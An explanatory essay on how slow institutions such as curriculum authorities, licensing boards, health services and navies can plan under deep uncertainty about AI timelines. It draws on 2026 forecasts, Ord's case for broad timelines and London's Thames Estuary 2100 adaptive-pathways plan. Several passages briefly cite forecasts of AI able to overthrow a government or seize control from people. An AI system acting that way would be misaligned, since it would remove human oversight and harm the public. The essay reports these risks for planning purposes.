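# How slow-moving institutions should plan under deep uncertainty about AI timelines

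## Why uncertain AI timelines are hard for slow institutions

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect on the world. Careful forecasters give a range of dates rather than a single year. Much of the debate is about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy, science or security on a civilisational scale. Short timelines have it arriving by about 2030, and long timelines after about 2040 or never. Serious forecasters hold both views, and many expect something in between.

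A business that plans by the quarter can tolerate disagreement of this size and change course as evidence comes in. Schools, licensing bodies, health services and armed forces are in a harder position because they need years to carry out a decision and are then bound by it for years more. A ministry or navy that makes a decision today is therefore choosing for both kinds of future. Most of the literature on how to plan in that position is older than the current debate about AI, and much of it grew out of work on water, energy and climate.

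### Capability, deployment and transformation

People who disagree about AI timelines are often forecasting different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the forecasting literature for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Language models drafted most of the text and the human authors checked it. The review distinguishes three events: capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms and public bodies build the capability into widely used products and routines. Transformation begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist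 who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

For a navy, the first of these dates can be the one that matters. A rival that learned to find submerged submarines with AI's help would gain an advantage as soon as the method worked, with no product launch and probably no announcement. Sarma and colleagues advise tying safety and security measures to capability, since a dangerous capability can have consequences long before it spreads.

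A licensing board has more reason to watch deployment, because it certifies that newcomers can practise competently with the tools practitioners actually use. A model that drafts sound contracts in a laboratory doesn't change what a junior lawyer needs to know until junior lawyers widely use it.

Deployment also affects schools, through homework and coursework, but the larger question for a curriculum is what work and civic life will demand of pupils as adults, which depends on transformation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour and education policy can track economic change, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. This advice suits adult retraining schemes better than schools, because a child who starts school at five leaves at eighteen. If a ministry waits until the change appears in employment statistics, about thirteen year groups will already be partway through the old curriculum.

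The choice of event changes what people recommend. In 2024 wargames that Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) and how much time they believed they had.

### Uncertainty without agreed odds

Even planners who have settled on one event cannot look up its probability as an insurer looks up the probability of a house fire. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved *risk* for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but it knows roughly how many in ten thousand will, so it can pool them and face a fairly steady cost. Knight used *uncertainty*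 for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of transformative AI is uncertain in this sense because there are no earlier instances to group it with.

Knight also made a concession that weakens his own distinction. He wrote that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into a fraction and regards it like any other probability, so whether the uncertainty was measurable makes no difference to how the person acts. An education minister could likewise take the median date from a survey of experts and plan for that year.

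The trouble is that a public institution seldom has one mind to form the opinion. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, gave the wider problem the name it now carries. *Deep uncertainty*, in their definition, is a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- which models describe the forces that will shape the future;
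- which probabilities to attach to the main variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI timelines meet all of these conditions. Forecasters disagree about the model itself, such as whether AI that speeds up AI research will lead to rapid further gains. They also disagree about the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Two officials who accepted the same forecast could still disagree about values. One might put more weight on security and the other on innovation, or they might disagree about what schooling is for.

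Sarma and colleagues think that some inputs to the forecasts still carry real predictive signal, including trends in computing power and the sums that investors are committing. But deep uncertainty makes it unwise to stake everything on the central estimate. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a best guess may fail when events turn out differently, and the Channel Tunnel is a fair example. Most forecasts of its traffic left out budget airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than planners had predicted, and it could not be made smaller to match demand.

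### When an institution can afford to wait

An institution facing uncertain AI timelines can wait for better evidence only if the time left once that evidence arrives is at least as long as the time the institution needs to act.

*Lead time* is the time from a decision to its first real effect. The *commitment period* is how long the decision then binds the institution. The figures below are rough and vary by country. The last column uses the midpoint of each range.

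| Decision | Lead time | Commitment period | If taken in 2027, in force from about |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national school curriculum | 3–5 years, from the start of a review to the first lessons | about 10 years | 2031 to 2041 |
| Training a medical specialist | 9–13 years, from entering medical school to independent practice | a career of 30 years or more | 2038 to 2068 or later |
| A redesigned licensing exam | 5–10 years, from the first studies to the first sitting | 10–20 years | 2035 to 2050 |
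| A new class of submarine | 15–20 years, from early design to the first patrol | 30–40 years for each boat | 2045 to 2080 |

All four decisions take effect after 2030 and remain in force after 2040. If AI timelines are short, the world would already have changed by the time the decisions took effect, while on long timelines the change might come while they are in force.

*Warning time* (W) is the interval between a recognisable signal of a change and the change itself. An institution that waits for the signal before preparing will be ready in time only if W is at least as long as its lead time (L). If W is shorter, the institution will be unready for L − W years after the change. To avoid that gap, it would have to start preparing L − W years before the signal.

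With three years of warning, a new curriculum would arrive about a year late, a new exam between four and five years late, a newly trained specialist eight years late and a new submarine more than fourteen years late. With ten years of warning, the curriculum authority and the examiners could both wait and still finish in time, but the medical school would be a year late and the navy seven or eight.

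These calculations assume that someone notices the signal immediately. An institution that reviews its plans every five years can lose up to five years of warning before anyone acts. Sarma and colleagues point out that if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, even annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

How much warning AI will give is disputed. For an institution that cares about transformation, the warning time is the gap between the earlier stages, capability and deployment, and the transformation itself. When American factories took up electricity, productivity across the sector rose only two to four decades after the first adoption. A gap like that would give even a navy time to respond. Sarma and colleagues counter that software can spread quickly, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But that figure shows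 how fast a product can spread once it exists, while the electrical one shows how long an economy took to reorganise around a technology it was already using. Fast uptake is therefore weak evidence that reorganisation will also be quick. Sarma and colleagues also raise a stronger reason to expect a short gap, which is that sufficiently capable AI systems could help to deploy themselves.

An institution with too little warning might decide to act before any signal appears, but a long commitment period would make a mistake hard to reverse. If a health service cut its intake of trainees in expectation of AI and turned out to be wrong, it would discover the shortage about a decade later and need roughly another decade to repair it. *Lock-in* is a state in which changing course has become very difficult or impossible. Institutions with long lead times, which push them to decide early, also tend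 to have long commitment periods.

### Steering early or knowing late

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a closely related problem. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, explains the argument that groups with an interest in the technology's survival have formed around it by then.

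Collingridge was writing about people who try to steer a technology. A school or a navy has little say over how AI develops, but it faces the same dilemma with its own plans. A syllabus or a ship is very easy to change while it is still being planned, but nobody knows then which change to make. The right change may be clear later, but it is much harder to make once the textbooks are in classrooms and the ship is built.

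*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies often escaped the dilemma. Sometimes the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emitted pollutants whose chemistry was already understood. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the risk was confined to a limited number of facilities or to highly standardised designs, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could build in several layers of protection. The article finds control harder where the harm depends on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and where the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. General-purpose AI fits both descriptions, so planners can take only limited comfort from past success with power stations and aircraft.

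Genus and Stirling list several remedies that Collingridge proposed, including keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making technology less sensitive to error. The central idea is *corrigibility*, which means that people can discover a mistake in a decision quickly and cheaply, and then fix it at little expense. A system of many small units is easier to correct than one that depends on a few very large ones. A regulator that grants permissions one at a time can follow that advice, but a navy cannot easily do so with submarines.

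### The pacing problem, and the case for being slow

Lawyers call this lag the *pacing problem*. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), the legal scholar Gary Marchant says it arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. He gives the example of nanotechnology, which some participants in discussions fifteen years earlier had insisted only binding law could govern. In 2021 the United States still had no binding law specific to the field. An earlier book by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), attributes the gap to science and technology speeding up while legal and ethical oversight slowed down.

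Bodies that only have to write reports face the same pressure. Sarma and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI capabilities had advanced too fast for its annual cycle.

Marchant proposes *soft law*, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that have no direct legal force but that their makers can adopt and revise quickly. But when Marchant and a colleague collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised.

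Other writers doubt that the lag is always a fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, challenges the assumption that rapid technical change calls for similarly rapid lawmaking, which it describes as intuitive, widely held and often wrong. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* warns that regulators who hurry may write rules for an innovation that soon fizzles out, or write them badly because they do not yet understand what they are regulating. On the other side, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research on generative AI in which many of the risks became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely. Much of the disagreement is about whether a premature rule or a late one is harder to undo, which varies from case to case.

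Schools and professions have further reasons to move slowly. A qualification is useful because strangers can tell what it means. An employer can compare someone who passed an exam five years ago with someone who passed last summer, but every change to the content makes that comparison a little less reliable. Changes can also be unfair between cohorts. Students choose subjects, borrow money and spend years preparing under published rules. If examiners change the test halfway through, two candidates born a year apart may compete for the same post on different terms. Examiners therefore give long notice and often run the old and new versions side by side.

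Safety is another reason. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the risks of a complex system are hardest to assess just after a significant innovation, and that understanding improves as operators gain experience with a stable or standardised design. A fleet or a hospital that changed its procedures with every new software release would keep losing the benefit of that experience.

Some delay protects nobody, and the actuaries also list less creditable causes of delay in the regulatory process and in the regulators themselves. An institution that wants a shorter lead time therefore has to work out which of its delays are useful. For example, it may have good reason to keep two years' notice to students but not a two-year wait for a committee.

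### Four methods of planning

Planners in other fields have developed several ways to make long commitments without first agreeing on a forecast. Four of them bear directly on slow institutions and AI:

- *Adaptive pathways*: planners map out a sequence of possible actions and move from one to the next when an indicator they are watching reaches a set value.
- *Robust decision making*: analysts test plans by computer against hundreds to millions of futures and look for one that performs acceptably across the whole range, even if it is best in none.
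- *Real options analysis*: analysts estimate what it is worth to keep the right, without the duty, to take, expand, delay or abandon an investment later.
- *Scenario planning*: planners write a few coherent descriptions of possible futures and test their plans against each, without treating any of them as a prediction.

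## How far AI forecasts spread and how fast they move

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought their AI timelines forward, some by years. They did so partly because of a report by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers had spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) recounts that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though the researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

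### Forecasts as of December 2026

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. They forecast when AI will reach two thresholds. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

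Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group settled on that condition in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after noticing that its published method implicitly allowed for slowdowns while some members assumed there would be none. An institution that wants a calendar date therefore has to add its own allowance for regulation or an agreed pause.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the update but thought some people were overreacting. His second post, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), quotes a summary of the more alarming view held by Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel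 (2026) described abandoning that view over three months.

Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed the chance of an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that AI soon becomes more competent than any human expert.

The remaining figures come from two larger groups, Metaculus and LEAP. Metaculus is a public website that combines its members' forecasts. LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a panel of experts and *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post on whether anyone can score such predictions, gives LEAP's definition of AGI and the panel's median date for it.

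| Forecaster and date | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same condition |
| Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
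| Christiano, in Mowshowitz, 20 November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows development |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel, 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel, 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel, 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
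| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | Median September 2027; middle half of the forecast September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030; middle half of the forecast 2028 to 2036 |
| LEAP panel, in Lee, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

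Forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher long before AI could do 90% of office work at an acceptable price. Some forecasts don't specify a threshold. Lee gives the example of the 2026 edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. It predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to say for certain whether the prediction came true.

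But Kokotajlo and Erdil forecast the same event and still differed by more than 30 percentage points. They disagree about whether a feedback loop in which AI makes AI research more efficient can run for a long time on a fixed stock of chips before it fizzles out. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too thin to give it more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

Patel finds the loop more plausible because of AI's record in mathematics, where it has been strongest on well-defined problems and much weaker at asking deep questions or founding new fields. That weakness is a serious limitation for mathematicians, who want understanding as well as answers, but it matters less to an AI company, which mainly wants to know whether a new training method produces a better model and can test this by experiment.

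### How quickly forecasts move

At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an *automated coder* (AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using) was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August the group reported little further change, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's November estimate implied. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

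Forecasts also move to later dates. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system was April 2030 in early 2025. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 shows April 2033, and later in 2026 the median was November 2030. A ministry that began a four-year curriculum review in early 2025 would have seen the date pushed back by three years and then brought forward by more than two before the review was half finished.

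Forecasts have changed much more over a longer period. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. This means the expected date moved about 40 years earlier.

Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have also shifted abruptly. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues, reporting the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The results are now mainly of historical interest. The median date for *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey a year earlier. Almost all the questions were identical in the two surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey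 on Progress in AI* (2023), so new wording doesn't explain the change.

Wording strongly affected answers within the survey. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, although a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would seem to leave them little work. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same threshold in different ways can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

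A forecast shift of 13 years in a single year is longer than a typical curriculum stays in use. If a ministry designs a curriculum around the median forecast when the review begins, that forecast may well be out of date by the time teaching starts. Updating the plan whenever the median moves would not solve this, because the ministry would have changed course twice since early 2025 and ended up roughly where it started.

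### How well forecasters have done

Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting is too immature a field for anyone to choose between conflicting forecasts by track record. Too few forecasts have resolved to show whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Few outsiders have independently checked the most influential models, and AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release, after which the scores are of little use for measuring progress. Expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat that agreement as evidence but warn that all the methods have serious limitations.

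Short-range forecasts are easier to score, and most of the wrong ones have underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

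AI has also outpaced forecasts in programming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI would score 33% on a test of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. According to Todd, it had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasters have since adjusted, though unevenly. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028. The median expert gave 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

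All these errors concern capability. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right about that. A school or licensing board that cares mostly about deployment and transformation therefore can't assume that every milestone will arrive earlier than forecast.

Short-range accuracy has not shown whose long-range forecasts are right, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did a little better on questions about 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups disagree about whether AI will eventually speed up AI research, which has very little effect on benchmark scores one year ahead.

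### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord argues that people should stop trying to decide which AI timeline is right. He defines the endpoint of these timelines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

Ord's argument starts from the fact that well-informed people from several fields have looked at the evidence and still disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of dates has to believe they see the matter more clearly than most of these people, and Ord thinks nobody is in a good position to believe that. This premise would fail if one camp had a clearly better track record, but neither does yet.

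Ord then points out that individual experts are also unsure. Kokotajlo was known for short timelines, yet when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive by 2028, the year he considered most likely. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Every 80% interval in a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023 was at least 50 years wide.

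Ord concludes from lasting disagreement and wide individual ranges that a reasonable person should hold "neither short timelines nor long timelines — but broad timelines". His own median for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. This implies a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126 or never.

Institutions should plan for the whole range of dates, because a single date leaves out most of the information in a forecast. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. By that forecast, a planner who acted only on the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

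The same exercise works for a curriculum in force from 2031 to 2041. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, before the curriculum takes effect. The median is 2038, so there is at least another 30% chance that it arrives while the curriculum is in force. That leaves a less than 50% chance that the curriculum runs its full term before transformative AI arrives.

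Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to choose whichever credible date is most convenient. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't act as though it won't just because experts also find that outcome credible. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord expects it to last until the events are upon us, when only the crudest responses will be possible. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about defence planners, who prepare for serious, hard-to-handle contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are.

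Kokotajlo's forecast has moved sharply earlier since Ord wrote, so that example is already out of date. But the argument depends only on forecasters continuing to disagree, and they still disagreed in the November debate. Even there, the probability Erdil gave for an intelligence explosion before 2029 was far too high for a careful planner to ignore.

### Whether this is ordinary risk after all

Someone might object that Ord's argument leaves no deep uncertainty. A minister who can write down a median of 2038 and an 80% interval can also multiply costs by probabilities and choose the best option, much as an insurer would. Knight's concession that people treat an opinion like any other probability lends the objection some support.

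For some decisions the objection is correct. Suppose a health service could spend *c* now on preparations that would prevent a loss of *L* if transformative AI arrived within five years. On average, the spending pays for itself if the probability *p* of arrival exceeds *c*/*L*. Ord's *p* is about 20%, while Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast implied about 50%, for a slightly different threshold. Preparing is therefore worthwhile under both forecasts if it costs 10% of the loss it would prevent, and under neither if it costs 70%. In either case, the health service can decide without settling which forecast is right.

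At 35%, the answer depends on whose forecast the health service adopts. It could average the two forecasts, but there is no record of past successes to show how much weight each deserves. Even a survey doesn't yield one obvious distribution. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts first fit a curve to each researcher's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps call for judgement.

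A forecast of dates also leaves out much of what an institution needs to know. The calculation above takes *L* as given, but a hospital doesn't know how AI would change the demand for doctors or how much preparing now would help. Probabilities are worth using where they settle a decision, but a broad distribution over dates doesn't by itself turn deep uncertainty into the kind of risk insurers handle.

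### Whether to give short timelines extra weight

Ord recommends that governments, civil society and academics hedge by putting somewhat more effort into short timelines than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for early arrival. A planner who gives early arrival a 20% chance would then give it somewhat more than 20% of the effort.

Another argument for giving short timelines extra weight is that researchers can change direction later more easily than they can recover lost time. Those who prepare for 2028 can turn to other problems if AI hasn't arrived by then, but if they prepare for 2045 and it arrives in 2028, most of their work comes too late.

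Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions how far this reasoning applies. The paper, which describes itself as a rough research note, is written for people and funders trying to reduce the dangers of AI. In its framework, the weight a timeline deserves is its probability multiplied by its *leverage*, or how much good an effort would do if that timeline turned out to be true. It compares timelines in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

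They accept that short timelines carry a higher risk that AI seizes control from people, and that fewer people would be working on that risk. But more time lets money, skills and understanding accumulate. The number of people working on such problems has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be between two and six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Some long-term work, such as building up AI safety research in China, also has to start now, and focusing on short timelines first would delay it.

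The authors also estimate that a future in which people kept control would be 30–50% more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, chiefly because a fast, early transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. If the difference is 50%, cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline is worth as much as cutting it by 1.5 points on the 2027 one. Researchers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce the risk by at least that much more on the 2027 timeline, and should focus on it. Funders often can't, because it is hard to spend very large sums well in a hurry. The authors favour focusing on timelines of ten years or more for work to improve a future in which people have kept control.

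These estimates depend heavily on judgements about geopolitics and the value of the distant future, so the exact percentages deserve little confidence. The framework is more useful than the numbers. It separates the probability of a scenario from leverage, which is how much each hour of work would achieve if that scenario happened. The November 2026 forecasts raised the probability of early arrival, which is a reason to do more about it, but they did not by themselves show that leverage is higher in that case.

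Ord similarly thinks that specialists in AI risk may already have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early date. Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have an effect. If there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord guesses that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

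A slow institution's leverage depends first on lead time. A submarine that makes its first patrol in 2045 can't help its navy if AI transforms warfare in 2029, however likely 2029 becomes. An institution that gives more weight to short timelines should therefore direct the extra effort to measures it can finish in time, such as emergency plans or changes to how it uses existing ships and staff. The argument about changing direction is also weaker here, because a health service that cuts its intake of trainees can't quickly make up the shortfall, whereas a research group can take up a new subject within months.

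Mowshowitz proposes a test that doesn't require estimating leverage. A plan is bad if it needs more time than an early arrival would leave, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. No new curriculum could pass the first part on its own, because it takes too long to introduce. To pass, a ministry would have to pair the curriculum with something quicker, such as guidance to teachers that it can rewrite every year.

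## The Thames flood plan: deciding in stages as signals arrive

London lies on a tidal river, and flood defences along 80 kilometres of the Thames Estuary protect the city from the sea. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, they include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, nine major barriers and gates, and more than 400 smaller structures. The Agency is the public body that manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England.

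Engineers designed this system in the twentieth century for the water levels they expected then. The sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990 onwards, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of ten years of monitoring. Nobody knows how fast it will rise over the rest of the century, because that depends on future emissions and the Antarctic ice. The Agency plans around the highest scenario in the official British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and tests its plans against other scenarios.

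A new barrier takes decades to plan and build. The Agency could build one too early and pay for a structure that London did not yet need, perhaps in the wrong place, or build one too late and leave more than a million people at greater risk. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, therefore sets out several possible sequences of work and postpones the choice between them until a decision is necessary. The plan has become a standard example of *adaptive pathways*.

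### How adaptive pathways work

The system centres on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates at Woolwich in east London. Upstream, the river walls hold back ordinary high tides. When a North Sea storm pushes the tide too high for those walls, the Agency closes the barrier. Downstream, the walls must withstand storm tides on their own. As the sea rises, the barrier will have to close more often, which leaves less time for maintenance and obstructs shipping. The Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average.

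In 2013 the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published a general version of the method under the name *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. It draws partly on assumption-based planning, a military method in which planners watch the assumptions that a plan depends on. In outline, planners take these steps:

1. They state what they want to achieve and what they don't know.
2. For each measure, old or new, they work out the conditions under which it would stop being good enough. Haasnoot and colleagues call this an *adaptation tipping point*. The Thames planners call it a threshold.
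3. They use scenarios to estimate when each threshold might arrive.
4. They work out which measures can follow which, and draw the sequences as a map, rather like a metro map on which passengers can change lines at certain stations.
5. They choose what to do first and what they must do now to keep the later options available.
6. They choose signposts to watch, and set a trigger on each that leaves enough time to act before the threshold.
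7. They carry out the first actions, keep watching, and revise the plan.

The second step does most to make the method useful under deep uncertainty, because two scientists who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the water level at which a particular wall is too low. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet on the Thames plan, gives numerical thresholds. Heights are in metres above Ordnance Datum, the reference level on British maps, and an extreme water level is one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any year.

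| Defence | Threshold | Work to finish before then |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream walls | Extreme water level at Southend passes 5.24 m | Raise the walls by 0.3 or 0.6 m, depending on location |
| Upstream walls | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | Raise the walls by 0.5 m, and by the same again later |
| Thames Barrier | Extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise the downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m |

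All the pathways begin with the same work on the existing walls and split when the barrier needs upgrading or replacing. The Agency could improve the existing barrier. It could turn four areas of marsh into basins that take in water during a storm tide, which would let it put off upgrading the barrier. It could build a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach. Or it could build a barrier with locks and a second set of gates, or convert an existing one to that design, so that the gates could close on many ordinary high tides while ships still passed.

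The Agency finds that the first three approaches have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. Locks are too expensive to justify on current projections, but the Agency expects to need them by 2120 whichever option it chooses now. A wrong choice would therefore cost money, but the Agency could still build the locks later.

To keep its options open, the Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, but demand for land along the estuary is very high. It has marked out areas of interest covering four square kilometres at Long Reach and seven at Gravesend Reach.

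The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, barrier closures, and the number of people and buildings at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

### What the first full review changed

The Environment Agency finished its first full review in 2023. It kept the planned wall heights and changed only some of the dates. The main changes appear in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and the Agency's current guidance.

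| Step | Original deadline | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decision on the Thames Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Upgraded or new barrier in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of upstream walls | 2100 | 2090 |

The monitoring review had already suggested that the upstream walls might need raising sooner, because the Agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher estimate of today's spring tides. But closures of the barrier showed no statistically significant upward trend. The Agency had closed it 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but more than ten times in only two other years. Planners who waited for a clear rise in closures would have had no reason to move the date.

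The Agency moved the barrier decision for a different reason. It now allows more time for planning and approval before construction, though it still expects to need the new or upgraded barrier by 2070. The original plan had favoured upgrading the existing barrier or building at Long Reach, but the review also made two other options viable again because the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer. The Agency will reassess all the options by 2030.

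### The latest date for a decision

The plan depends on a short calculation. If *T* is the date at which a threshold is expected and *L* is the lead time, the latest safe decision date *D* is:

*D* = *T* − *L*

For the barrier, *T* is 2070. The original decision date of 2050 allowed a lead time of 20 years, and the current date of 2040 allows 30. The Agency moved the date because it had allowed too little time for its own procedures, not because of a change in the sea. It made a similar correction downstream, where it now allows 10 to 15 years rather than 5 to plan improvements due in 2040. That moves the latest date to start planning from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030.

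The result is only as accurate as the estimate of *T*. If the barrier reached its threshold in 2060, the Agency would have to decide by 2030. Using the highest official scenario gives some protection against overestimating *T*, though the sea could still rise faster than that scenario projects.

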